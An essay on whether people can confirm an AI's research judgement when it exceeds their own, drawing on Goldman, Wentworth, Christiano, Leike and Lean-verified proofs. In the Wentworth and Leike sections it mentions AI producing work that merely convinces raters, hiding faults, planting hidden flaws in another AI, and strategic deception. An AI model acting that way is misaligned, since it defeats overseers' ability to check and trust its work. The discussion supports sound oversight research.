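# Can people confirm an AI's research judgement when it is better than their own?

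## What research taste is and what confirming it could mean

Research taste is the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from results. Scientists rely on it for decisions that no rule settles, such as whether a line of work deserves two years of effort, whether an odd reading is a discovery or an instrument fault, and when to give up. Taste develops slowly because researchers get feedback on it only a few times a year. Testing a single research idea often takes months, as Chris Olah pointed out in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021).

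AI systems have begun to make the same kinds of decision. If one became better at this than every human expert, the experts would have to use their own weaker judgement to decide whether to follow its advice. It is unclear whether they could establish that the AI's taste is better, or tell its best advice from a plausible mistake.

Research taste has two parts. Strategic taste is skill in choosing which problems to work on. Experimental taste is skill in designing experiments and interpreting their results once the problem is chosen. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests AI models against human experts, defines research taste to include both parts but measures only the experimental one. Other researchers define the term differently. Olah uses it only for choosing good problems. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) uses it for judging which experiments are worth running before anyone knows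 their outcomes, and *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes choosing what to read. A claim that a model "has taste" therefore needs to be checked for which skills it covers, because the model may design excellent experiments for a problem that isn't worth working on.

People with good taste often cannot explain it. In passages in Brain Pickings' *On Scientific Taste* (2012), W. I. B. Beveridge, a pathologist who wrote about scientific method, compares it to an ear for prose. A writer usually feels that a sentence is correct and only occasionally checks the grammar, and a scientist may pick a fruitful subject in the same way, on vague hints. Some excellent scientists would therefore fail a test that asked for their reasons, which matters for anyone planning to test an AI's judgement that way.

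### Oracles and three kinds of task

The problem is easiest to see with an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied oracles as a possible way to use a very capable AI safely, and found that even this narrow approach raises considerable difficulties. One difficulty is that an oracle runs no experiments, so people must act on its advice about what to study before they can find out whether the advice was good.

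How hard an answer is to check depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-run safety research could contain serious errors that no reviewer notices. It places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on them. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether an object in a photograph is a bus, even though hardly anyone could write down exactly what makes it one.

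The difficult cases are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. A charity or a university could cancel out random errors by asking more experts, but not errors that the experts share.

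Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the hard-to-supervise tasks. Steering includes deciding which directions deserve resources, and it is the same thing as strategic taste. Experimental taste can be easier to supervise, at least when the problem comes with a score.

### Twenty proposals

Suppose a charity that funds research on a degenerative disease has money for one project and twenty proposals to choose from. It asks an oracle to rank them, and the oracle's first choice is a plan to study a certain enzyme. All five experts on the charity's panel have rejected that plan because they think the enzyme is a by-product of the disease. Whether the charity can confirm that the oracle is right depends on what "confirm" means, and people confuse at least four meanings.

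Philosophers have studied a closely related problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can justifiably trust one putative expert over a rival without first becoming an expert, and listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Goldman's layperson has no opinion on the disputed question, or none worth relying on. The panel is in one respect worse placed, because its members have firm opinions that conflict with the AI's.

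The charity might want to follow the oracle's reasons, so the experts ask for its argument and work through it. If they come to accept the premises, and accept that the premises support the conclusion, they no longer need to trust the oracle. In this case they get as far as a step that rests on a pattern across thousands of patient records, which is too faint for any of them to see. They have neither confirmed nor refuted the ranking. Goldman allows for a weaker, indirect kind of support. If the oracle rebuts every objection while the experts leave its own objections unanswered, a listener has some reason to think that it knows more. But Goldman thinks this evidence needs careful handling, since a skilled debater can give the same impression through polish, which language models also have.

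Checking the answer directly requires no argument from the oracle. The proposal includes a claim that levels of the enzyme rise years before the first symptoms. A technician measures old blood samples from the charity's freezer and finds that the claim is true. But the charity wanted to know whether this is the best of the twenty proposals, and no comparable procedure exists for checking that.

Scoring the advice against later results takes longer. Suppose the charity overrules its panel, and eight years later a drug that blocks the enzyme slows the disease. Goldman's example of a delayed check is an eclipse. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. A source that is repeatedly right about such things can earn trust from people who never learn how it reaches its answers.

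Judgements about research proposals are harder to check than predictions of eclipses. The charity funded only one project, so nobody knows whether one of the other nineteen would have done better. A single success may also be luck. If the charity had followed its panel's advice, there would be no result to score.

Kanke avoided this problem on a small scale by having every experiment run. Six AI models proposed 415 small experiments, in sets of five, and ranked each set. Separate AI agents then attempted all of them, including those ranked last, which was practical because each experiment had at most 45 minutes on a single graphics processor. Even then, the outcomes did not show which experiments had been most worth running, because an experiment that missed its proposer's target was often still informative. Kanke therefore also had three AI models, two of them also proposers, rate the value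 of each experiment. Running all twenty of the charity's medical projects would not be feasible.

That leaves agreement among experts, and here the proposal has failed outright, by five votes to none. How much the vote should count depends on how the five reached their opinions. Suppose that each expert, judging alone, rejects 80% of bad proposals and 40% of good ones. One rejection then multiplies the odds that the proposal is bad by 0.8/0.4, which is 2. Five independent rejections multiply the odds by 2 five times over, which is 32. If four of the experts simply follow the fifth, their votes add nothing and the figure stays at 2. Goldman derives the general condition from the probability calculus. When expert X already believes a hypothesis H (here, that the proposal is bad), the agreement of expert Y adds support only if

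P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A panel's vote can be weaker evidence even if no member copies another, because experts who learned from the same teachers and read the same journals may make the same mistakes. Goldman thinks this kind of dependence is widespread.

So the same proposal fails the tests of reasons and agreement, passes a direct check on one of its claims, and passes the test of results eight years later, by which time some of the panel may have changed their minds. Such splits also occur in real research. Kanke recounts a case in which expert researchers, judging blind, rated language models' ideas as more novel than people's. The models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out.

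### Why useful advice is hard to check

An oracle can improve the charity's choices only if it sometimes gives answers that the panel would not have reached. If its rankings always matched the panel's, it would only save the panel some time.

Suppose the panel and the oracle each judge 100 pairs of proposals, and one proposal in each pair is better. The panel picks the better one in 70 pairs and the oracle in 80. Both are right about 60 pairs and both are wrong about 10. They disagree about the other 30, and the oracle is right about 20 of those. The charity could gain accuracy from the oracle only in these 30 pairs. But the panel thinks the oracle is wrong in all 30, and it is correct about 10 of them. The panel can't identify those 10 from its verdicts alone, because it disagreed with the oracle every time. It might do somewhat better by considering how sure it feels in each case, if its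 confidence is related to its accuracy.

Zhong and colleagues had AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature published up to the end of 2025, and compared them with papers that human researchers published in 2026. When experts reviewed a selection without knowing who had written what, they gave the lowest marks to AI proposals whose ideas matched no human paper. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. They are probably right about these models, but their method could not detect a good idea that a whole field wrongly dismisses, because such an idea would also match no paper and get low marks from reviewers.

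Some researchers believe such ideas are common. Christian Szegedy, whom Olah quotes, recalled that most of the "cool stuff" in his own research began as ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, because people whose dismissed ideas really were useless are less likely to tell the story.

A superior oracle could still be checkable, though, because people can sometimes recognise a right answer that they could not have produced. Few people can work out in their heads which two whole numbers, neither of them 1, multiply to give 8,633, but anyone with a pencil can verify that 89 and 97 do. If research judgements were like that, an oracle could be far beyond human ability and still be easy to check. But people can also fail to recognise a right answer. Someone who told a physicist in 1870 that the aether did not exist would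 have been right, and would probably have persuaded nobody. Bowkis and colleagues raise a harder possibility, in which an AI's argument depends on concepts so unfamiliar that people cannot follow it.

Producing good work can also be easier than recognising it. The auditors and novelty judges in Kanke's study found 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new, so the models could produce good ones. But Kanke found no evidence that the experiment a model picked as best from its own set was better than the first one it had written. Much of the disagreement is about how often research judgements resemble the multiplication and how often they resemble the aether.

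The disagreement now has practical consequences. In October 2026 Jaffe and Sherburn reported that their best human experts needed 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as the best model they tested to reach comparable scores, though only on problems the testers had chosen. So far, people still supply the strategic taste. Kanke notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas.

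The most pessimistic view is that only someone with taste can recognise it, so taste better than everyone's would look like error. Optimists reply that judging work is generally easier than producing it, so people can assess research choices they could never have made. Others expect people to fall short on their own but to judge well enough with help from AI systems or after being taught by them. Another group would trust any source whose judgements keep being borne out by results, whether or not people understand those judgements. For an oracle whose important answers nobody can check, some would base their trust on how its makers built and trained it. Some doubt that there is any fact to confirm, because they think good research taste has no standard independent of the people who do research and care about it.

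## The view that only someone with taste can recognise taste

The idea that people cannot confirm taste beyond their own is much older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates and Critias discuss whether someone who knows no medicine could tell a doctor from a person pretending to be one. Socrates concludes that a general ability to tell knowledge from ignorance, without knowledge of the particular subject, would not be enough. The examiner would have to judge whether the doctor's statements about health and disease were true and the treatments right, and only someone who knew medicine could do that. An examiner could therefore recognise only people who practised the same craft.

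Socrates and Critias had hoped that people could tell who had knowledge. People could then leave whatever they did not understand to those who did, and households and cities would run well. People now hope for something similar from an oracle.

Unlike Socrates' examiner, researchers who assess an AI practise the craft themselves, so on Plato's account they could tell that the AI knows their field. But they also need to know whether it is better at research than they are, and Socrates does not discuss how one doctor could recognise a better one. Pessimists think the same difficulty arises at every level of skill, so an average doctor can judge a great one no better than a patient can judge an average one.

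### The design paradox

In *Great Hackers*, the programmer and essayist Paul Graham (2004) described a modern version, which he called the design paradox. A company whose managers lack taste decides to make beautiful products by hiring a great designer, but the managers cannot tell from the candidates' portfolios which work is good. Graham thinks awards and previous jobs are little help, because they depend more on fashion and socialising than on ability. He blames the paradox for the ugliness of American cars.

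Graham also thinks that in many fields the hard part is deciding which problems to solve, which is strategic taste. His example is Google, whose founders started when the established web portals thought search was boring and unimportant. A panel of portal executives would probably have rejected the project.

In an earlier essay, *Hackers and Painters* (2003), Graham wrote that people who are confident they can recognise good design are no better at it than others, and may be worse. If that were true of research, the charity's panel could not improve its decisions by overruling the oracle only when it felt sure. Graham gives no data for the claim, so it is a reason to measure whether the panel is more accurate when it is more confident, rather than assume the two are unrelated.

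Even skilled people may fail to recognise skill in others. Graham took Trevor Blackwell for a complete idiot when they first met, but now believes he is a great programmer. Graham thinks programmers can judge one another only by working together on something difficult.

Yet Graham also believes that good products tend to win in the market, and most of their buyers could not have designed them. He recalls that people could tell the first Macintosh would be good just from its case. So the managers in his paradox may be unable to recognise a good designer but still find out whether they chose well when the product goes on sale.

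### A client who cannot tell

John Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) applies the argument to AI. Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people want, and some researchers hope to hand much of it to AI. Wentworth begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

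Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI to solve alignment would be in the client's position. They might ask for something incoherent without realising it, or misunderstand a correct answer. An expert who wanted to please them could supply work that looked right and hide its faults.

He thinks real clients are worse off than the one in the sketch, who at least has a competent expert in the room. A client who knows nothing about a subject may hire a charlatan, or someone confident but equally ignorant. Developers face the same problem when they train an AI on human ratings of its answers. If the raters cannot tell expert reasoning from a good imitation, they will reward both.

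The client may also never find out. Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model is an older kind that only continues text, so it produces words that might follow such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds no sign of deception, and their boss decides to trust the answer. None of them notices that the model was not making a forecast. People usually improve a method by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, but these three can't do that because they don't know anything has gone wrong.

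Wentworth gives a historical example in another essay, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774. The same year, a dairy farmer protected his wife and children from the disease by giving them cowpox, a milder infection. The king could have paid for any treatment, but thousands of people claimed to have one, and he could not tell which of them was right.

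### The argument in steps

Applied to research taste, the argument runs as follows.

1. To confirm that an AI has better research taste than any person, people must recognise that its judgements are good in cases where they would have judged differently.
2. Recognising a good research judgement takes much the same skill as making it.
3. An AI with taste beyond every human's makes good judgements that no person has the skill to make.
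4. So people cannot recognise those judgements as good, and cannot confirm that the AI's taste is better than theirs.

The view depends mostly on the claim that recognising good work takes much the same skill as doing it. There is good reason to believe this about some kinds of work. Suppose a researcher plans to test a drug by comparing patients who volunteered to take it with patients who refused. An experienced reviewer sees that the volunteers may have been healthier to begin with, so they might do better even if the drug is useless. A reviewer who would have designed the study the same way misses the problem, because noticing it takes the same knowledge as avoiding it.

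If the skills of judging and producing research are only "much the same", people could still recognise work somewhat better than their own. Suppose research skill had a score out of 100, and people could recognise work up to 10 points better than their own. Experts with a score of 70 could then confirm that an AI at 78 was better than they were, but they could not confirm this for an AI at 95, whose best proposals might look to them like mistakes. The claim that people can never confirm better taste than their own requires the two skills to be exactly equal. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, takes nearly the opposite view, that judging work is generally much easier than producing it.

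The first premise is also open to doubt. A chess player who loses twenty games in a row to the same opponent has excellent evidence that the opponent is better, even if the player understood none of the winning moves. To tell who won, the player only needs to know what checkmate is.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman, who starts from the *Charmides* passage, gives the main philosophical reply. He was answering the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman points out that the layperson may have other reasons, since someone who cannot follow a doctor's grounds for a diagnosis may still have evidence that the doctor has good grounds. That evidence can come from any of the five sources he lists, but he had human experts in mind, and some of the sources work less well for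 an AI that surpasses everyone.

Goldman calls a statement in an expert's argument esoteric if a novice cannot check whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. If an AI surpassed every human, some of its statements would be esoteric even to the leading researchers in the field. They could check the rest, and sometimes that would be enough to judge the argument. Otherwise they could only observe how well the AI argued, and it might argue well because training on people's ratings taught it what people find convincing. The charity could test for this by asking the oracle to defend its second choice as if it were its first. If the oracle out-argued the panel just as easily, the panel would learn that the oracle is good at arguing, but not which proposal is better.

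Agreement among experts is not much help either. Human experts will often disagree with the AI where it has most to offer, so the agreement would have to come from other AIs. But copies of one AI model are almost like a guru's blind followers, Goldman's example of people whose agreement adds no evidence. If a thousand copies recommend the enzyme project, the charity has learned little more than it would from one.

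Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can add something. The second expert may reach the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or may examine the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first had missed, and find that those objections fail. An AI from another company could do either. But if both companies trained their systems on the same scientific papers, the two AIs could share the mistakes in those papers, and the charity would need a way to find out how often they are both wrong.

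The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but he argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is false in general and that the formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. A large following would be some evidence that the guru's predictions were good if people had joined because those predictions kept coming true. Copies of an AI model did not choose which model to be copies of, so their number is not evidence of this kind.

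Credentials have a clearer limit. Goldman treats a degree or licence as another form of agreement, because examiners award it to people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. An AI can earn credentials in this sense by passing exams that human experts set and mark. The results may show that it has reached the experts' level, but they cannot show how far it has gone beyond that level if the marks depend on the experts' own opinions.

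Evidence of bias is more useful to non-experts, because they can often find it without understanding the subject. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader who knows no oncology can use those figures to decide how far to trust a favourable study. Similarly, the charity can ask who built the oracle, what they rewarded in training, and whether they profit if the enzyme project goes ahead. It can also check its own panel for bias. If three of the five experts have spent their careers on a rival theory of the disease, their votes against the enzyme should count for less.

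But finding no bias would not show that the oracle is competent, since an unbiased adviser can still be wrong. The charity also could not be sure that it had looked for bias in the right place. Goldman thinks a bias that affects a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect, and an AI trained on that field's papers could acquire the same bias without anyone intending it.

Goldman considers an expert's track record perhaps the best evidence a novice can have, and it is also the evidence that weakens least when the expert is an AI more skilled than any human. A car owner who cannot fix an engine can still see that it runs after a mechanic has worked on it. The owner would not need to know more to see this if the mechanic were ten times as skilled.

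Luck is a less plausible explanation for a success when there were many options and few would have worked. Goldman observes that a doctor chooses from tens of thousands of medicines, and that the engineers who first tried to land a spacecraft on the moon had indefinitely many sequences of steps to choose from. Someone who guessed would almost certainly fail. Suppose the charity ran three rounds of funding, with twenty proposals in each, and exactly one proposal in each round could lead to a treatment. An oracle that chose at random would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of picking all three. So three correct choices would be strong evidence of taste, even if nobody could explain any of them.

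A track record is useful evidence only if somebody has followed the advice and people can recognise the result. Goldman admits that novices can rarely get this evidence. A juror who hears two expert witnesses disagree, for example, cannot look up how often each has been right. But he adds that once people have confirmed some experts by their results, they have grounds for trusting those experts' opinions of others. People might likewise trust an AI with a proven record to assess a newer one, provided the record showed that it was good at judging other AIs.

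### Replies to Wentworth

Readers of Wentworth's essay raised two main objections, and he answered both in the discussion that followed. One reader thought the argument proved too much, because people successfully delegate mental work all the time. Tim Cook could not have designed every part of an iPhone, and no Boeing chief executive could have designed a whole airliner, yet both products work. According to this reader, delegation succeeds because it is often easier to be confident that work is correct than to do it.

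Wentworth replied that successful delegation usually has some other explanation. The client could often have done the work themselves. In other cases the work only has to impress people who cannot judge it, or the client is buying something fairly standard and other experts would notice if it were badly wrong. Placebos easily fool patients, for example, but other doctors have at least a rough idea of which treatments ought to work. He based this on his general impression of how business works, not a count of cases. If he is right that other experts matter, the success of ordinary delegation is little comfort to anyone who consults an AI more capable than any human, because no other expert could notice its mistakes.

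Wentworth gave the example of an uncle in the septic business who hired someone to write a simple app to keep track of customers. The app was a mess. A reader pointed out that the uncle didn't need to know how to program to see that it was slow and full of bugs. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle had no way to identify a good programmer in advance and could not afford to keep paying for complete apps until he got a good one. The uncle probably also did not know how much better a competent programmer's app would have been.

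Both of them were partly right. People can often tell that work is bad even when they could not have done it themselves, but they find it much harder to tell that nobody could have done better. The charity needs the second kind of judgement to choose the best of twenty proposals.

A third reader tried to state when a client with no expertise can delegate safely. The task must be achievable, the client must be able to offer a believable reward, and a non-expert must be able to tell whether the task succeeded. For instance, President Kennedy could have promised $500 million to any American organisation that landed astronauts on the moon, even if he knew nothing about rockets. Wentworth accepted most of this.

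On that account, Louis XV lacked a test rather than medical knowledge. Without knowing why cowpox worked, his officials could have followed a hundred people who had caught it and a hundred neighbours who had not, and counted how many in each group died in the next smallpox epidemic. But thousands of people were offering remedies and epidemics were infrequent, so somebody would have had to choose which remedies to test first. That choice takes strategic taste.

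The other main objection was that the argument would apply to human research too. If people cannot recognise a good solution to alignment when an AI proposes it, they presumably cannot recognise one from a colleague either. A review posted below the essay adds that if checking an idea were not generally easier than inventing it, good ideas would have no advantage in public discussion, and someone who had solved alignment would be no more persuasive than someone who had got it wrong. The reviewer does not believe the world is like that.

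Wentworth's answer was that people can improve their ability to judge. Working on the hardest parts of a problem themselves teaches them which questions to ask and which failures to look for, which makes them better clients. The essay recommends doing this and adds that partial knowledge is usually worth having. The boss who trusted the language model's forecast would have been more likely to see the mistake after thinking about how an AI can fail without being deceptive. People also know which steps they guessed at and which they checked in their own research, but they may not know this about an AI's work.

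This is a reasonable answer while AI systems are near the human level. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sets the goal of safely automating alignment research at or above the level of the top human experts. An AI that only matched those experts would still be very useful because it would work much faster, and they could judge its proposals about as well as they judge each other's, without having to recognise taste better than their own. Wentworth's remedy is for the client to become an expert, which works less well when the AI is far ahead, because no person would be an expert at that level.

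### What the argument establishes

The argument gives good reason to distrust one common method, in which experts read an AI's proposals and decide whether they seem wise. Experts who approve may have missed a flaw that only a better researcher would see, and experts who object may have missed something the AI saw. Years without complaints would not settle the matter either, because clients do not complain about failures they cannot recognise.

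The argument does not establish that people can never confirm taste better than their own. Recognising good work sometimes takes far less skill than doing it, as with the moon landing. A person can also learn that someone else is better without understanding how, as the losing chess player does. The argument is most convincing when neither way of confirming taste is available, because nobody can understand the reasons and no result will ever show which choice was best, as with the charity's nineteen unfunded proposals.

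## The view that judging work is easier than producing it

Christiano and Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, have made the main case that people can judge research they could not have done themselves. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano answered the claim that people could not check an AI's contributions to alignment research. He thought the claim conflicted with practical experience of research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gave no other argument there.

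Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) gives examples of things that are easier to judge than to produce. Spectators can tell who is winning a match, although hardly any could play at that level. Shoppers can compare phones they could not build. Employers spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working. If those assessments were worthless, firms that skipped them should be outcompeting the rest.

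Leike's example from research is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had separate committees review the same papers. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept it. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly because they would reject many of the same papers. Agreement also doesn't show that a decision was right, since both committees can make the same mistake.

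Leike lists exceptions too. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is really yours. Shoppers can't judge nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, and sellers offer many poor ones. He also warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than honest work. A malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in another AI just by controlling the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would approve the code.

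If Leike is right about research, people could leave most of the work to AI systems and spend their time judging it, discarding whatever they could not rigorously evaluate. That policy is cautious, but it would require the charity to ignore its oracle's ranking of the twenty proposals.

### Questions with short certificates

Leike's first example comes from computer science. Suppose a school must fit 60 exams into ten time slots so that no student has two exams at once. There are 10⁶⁰ ways to assign the exams, and no known method always finds one that works quickly. But anyone can check a finished timetable by going through it student by student. A working timetable is a certificate, which here means evidence that lets people quickly confirm that the answer to a question is yes.

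NP is the class of yes-or-no questions that have such certificates. "Quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find. Nobody has proved this. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic version of the claim, which researchers had regarded as a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

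The comparison with NP doesn't cover every kind of claim. If someone tells the school that no timetable works, or exactly how many work, there may be no quick way to check.

A broader objection, in the discussion of Wentworth's *My AI model delta compared to Christiano* (2024), is that the comparison with NP shows only that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy, because computer scientists put a question in NP on the basis that its answers are easy to check. Most practical questions don't have easily checked answers. For example, someone who wants the fridge that best serves their long-term values cannot write down a test that only the best fridge would pass. Even a formal proof that one fridge was best would not settle the question, because the buyer doesn't understand their own values well enough to tell whether the proof starts from the right assumptions.

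Another reader replied that this stretches the word "problem". Nobody has stated the choice of a fridge as a formal problem, so it doesn't make sense to place it outside NP. The correction is fair, and it applies equally to the charity. Nobody can produce a certificate that the enzyme project is the best of the twenty until somebody defines "best" precisely.

### What a Lean certificate confirms

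The view holds most clearly in mathematics, where a proof can serve as a certificate. Experts sometimes overlook a gap in a written proof, but if a person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results.

In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*. Its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, produced a complete proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed the conjecture in the late 2000s. They wanted to know whether a quantum computer could answer a yes-or-no question about a random string of 0s and 1s while reading the string exponentially fewer times than an ordinary computer.

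Researchers had already turned this into a question about polynomials. If a quantum computer reads the string T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial f in the bits of the string. The polynomial has degree d, which is at most 2T, and its values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all strings. PSI gives a small example with four bits:

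f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping the fourth bit always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.5², or 0.25. Flipping the first bit changes f by 0.2, but only in the half of all strings where the second bit is 1, so its influence is 0.2²/2, or 0.02. Let v be the variance of f, a measure of how much f varies between strings. According to the conjecture, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however long the string is. If so, an ordinary computer can read an influential bit, then look for another, until it can predict the quantum computer's answer for most strings. It needs more readings than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more.

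Lean accepted the proof, which confirms that the formal version of the statement follows from the definitions and axioms. Nobody has to trust the AI or follow its argument to know this. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it, because of the Lean certificate and because other experts had gone through the proof. In 2019 he had blogged about an attempted solution that turned out to be flawed.

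Lean cannot check that the formal statement matches what people meant. In a string of n bits, for example, it is easy to prove that some bit has an influence of at least 4v/n. This bound shrinks as the string gets longer, so it doesn't help with the question about quantum computers. If someone had mistakenly written this weaker claim when formalising the conjecture, Lean would still have accepted a proof of it. Somebody who knows the subject has to read the final statement and the definitions behind it.

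That is still far less work than reading the proof. When Anthropic models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, also in November 2026, they produced 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The statement of the hypothesis takes up a tiny fraction of that.

People also have to work out what a result means and whether it matters. After PSI's announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, and that he had never expected that kind to exist. The theorem doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers by finding a hidden pattern.

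Having a certificate for a proof doesn't mean people understand it either. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, some with Lean certificates. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards one of the results, and she thought its proof read like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

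The Aaronson-Ambainis proof is therefore good evidence of one part of research taste, deciding which ideas to pursue, because the AI's decisions led to a proof within three days. But people had chosen the problem, so the proof is not evidence of strategic taste.

### Defects that buyers miss

Wentworth thinks people overlook serious defects even in ordinary products. In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), he described the top-rated new portable air conditioner on Amazon, which had 4.7 stars out of 5. It blows hot air out of the window through a single hose, so on a hot day warm air leaks into the house from outside to replace it. A second hose would largely prevent this by bringing in outdoor air to carry the heat away. Wentworth found no review that mentioned the problem. Customers could feel cool air in front of the machine, so they thought it was working.

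He believes defects like this are common, because companies have no reason to fix what customers don't notice. Donors rarely see what a charity achieves, so mediocre charities keep getting money. Managers buy business software for its dashboards. Doctors go on using treatments that don't work, because even a real benefit would often be too small to notice. Regulators help only with problems they can recognise themselves.

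Christiano agreed that people can fail to fix problems even when they have plenty of time, but he thought Wentworth had exaggerated this one. He estimated the share of the cooling that a single-hose machine loses as

(outside temperature − inside temperature) / (exhaust temperature − inside temperature).

If it is 85°F outside and 70°F inside, and the exhaust is at 130°F, the loss is 15/60, or 25%. Christiano thought many buyers would accept that for the convenience of a single hose. He also pointed out that the official American efficiency rating already allowed for the leak. Wentworth found that about 80% of the rating came from a test in which the outside air was only 3°F warmer than the inside air, so the leak hardly mattered. Christiano accepted that the rating was too generous. In the discussion of Wentworth's *Preregistration* (2022), a plan to test the machine, he still estimated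 the buyers' own error at about 10%, since people mostly care about the room they are in.

Wentworth then ran the test, using cardboard for the second hose, and published *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022). He had predicted that the second hose would widen the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature by at least 50%, and more likely by 100%. Christiano had predicted 33% to 43%. The gap widened by 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high, so both predictions were too high.

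However, the room was about 13°F cooler than the air outside with the machine off, so the air conditioner did not cause most of the gap. When Wentworth compared the results with the room's temperature while the machine was off, two hoses cooled it about twice as well as one. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had chosen it after seeing the data. The two men later agreed on a summary that put the theoretical loss at 40%.

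This episode gives each side some support. Wentworth and Christiano knew which defect they were looking for and still chose a measurement that mostly missed it. Customers who had never heard of the defect had little chance of noticing it. But Wentworth had spotted it from a picture, which is much easier than designing an air conditioner. Christiano claimed that judging is easier than producing, which can be true even if judging is hard.

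Readers of Wentworth's 2024 essay made the same point. He replied that a single property people cannot check can be enough to cause disaster if their survival depends on it. Whether an AI is strategically deceiving them might be such a property. His reply is strong where one hidden flaw would be catastrophic, but weaker for a charity that can accept some bad projects as long as it funds better ones on average.

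### Work that is made to be approved

The air conditioner's manufacturer probably didn't set out to fool anyone, but an AI that learns from people's approval is under more direct pressure to do so, because its developers reward whatever convinces the raters. In the discussion of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Wentworth called this the main problem with leaving alignment research to AI. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

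Christiano said that in mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising good work is far easier than producing it, even without formal statements to check. In some other subjects he thought it was not much easier, and he placed alignment research somewhere in the middle. Wentworth replied that judging is much easier in subjects where people have already found precise definitions of what they care about, and that alignment researchers have not yet found theirs. But Christiano thought people could also recognise a good definition more easily than invent one.

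Christiano conceded that fooling a reviewer who has only a short time is obviously easier than doing good work. But if the reviewer has longer, and can hear from critics who know as much as the author, he expected that doing good work would fairly quickly become easier than fooling the reviewer.

Another participant was less hopeful and cited AES, a widely trusted encryption standard. Cryptographers had to discover many kinds of attack before they could recognise a good system. Designing AES itself took perhaps only a tenth as much effort, and cryptographers still cannot prove that it is secure. On this account, judging looks easy partly because earlier researchers did the hard work of learning how to judge.

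Wentworth also argued that, of all the possible ten-page documents that would look to a reviewer like good alignment proposals, only a tiny fraction would be good, because being good is a complicated further condition. One reader gave an illustration in which 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct, so a promising proposal picked at random has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct.

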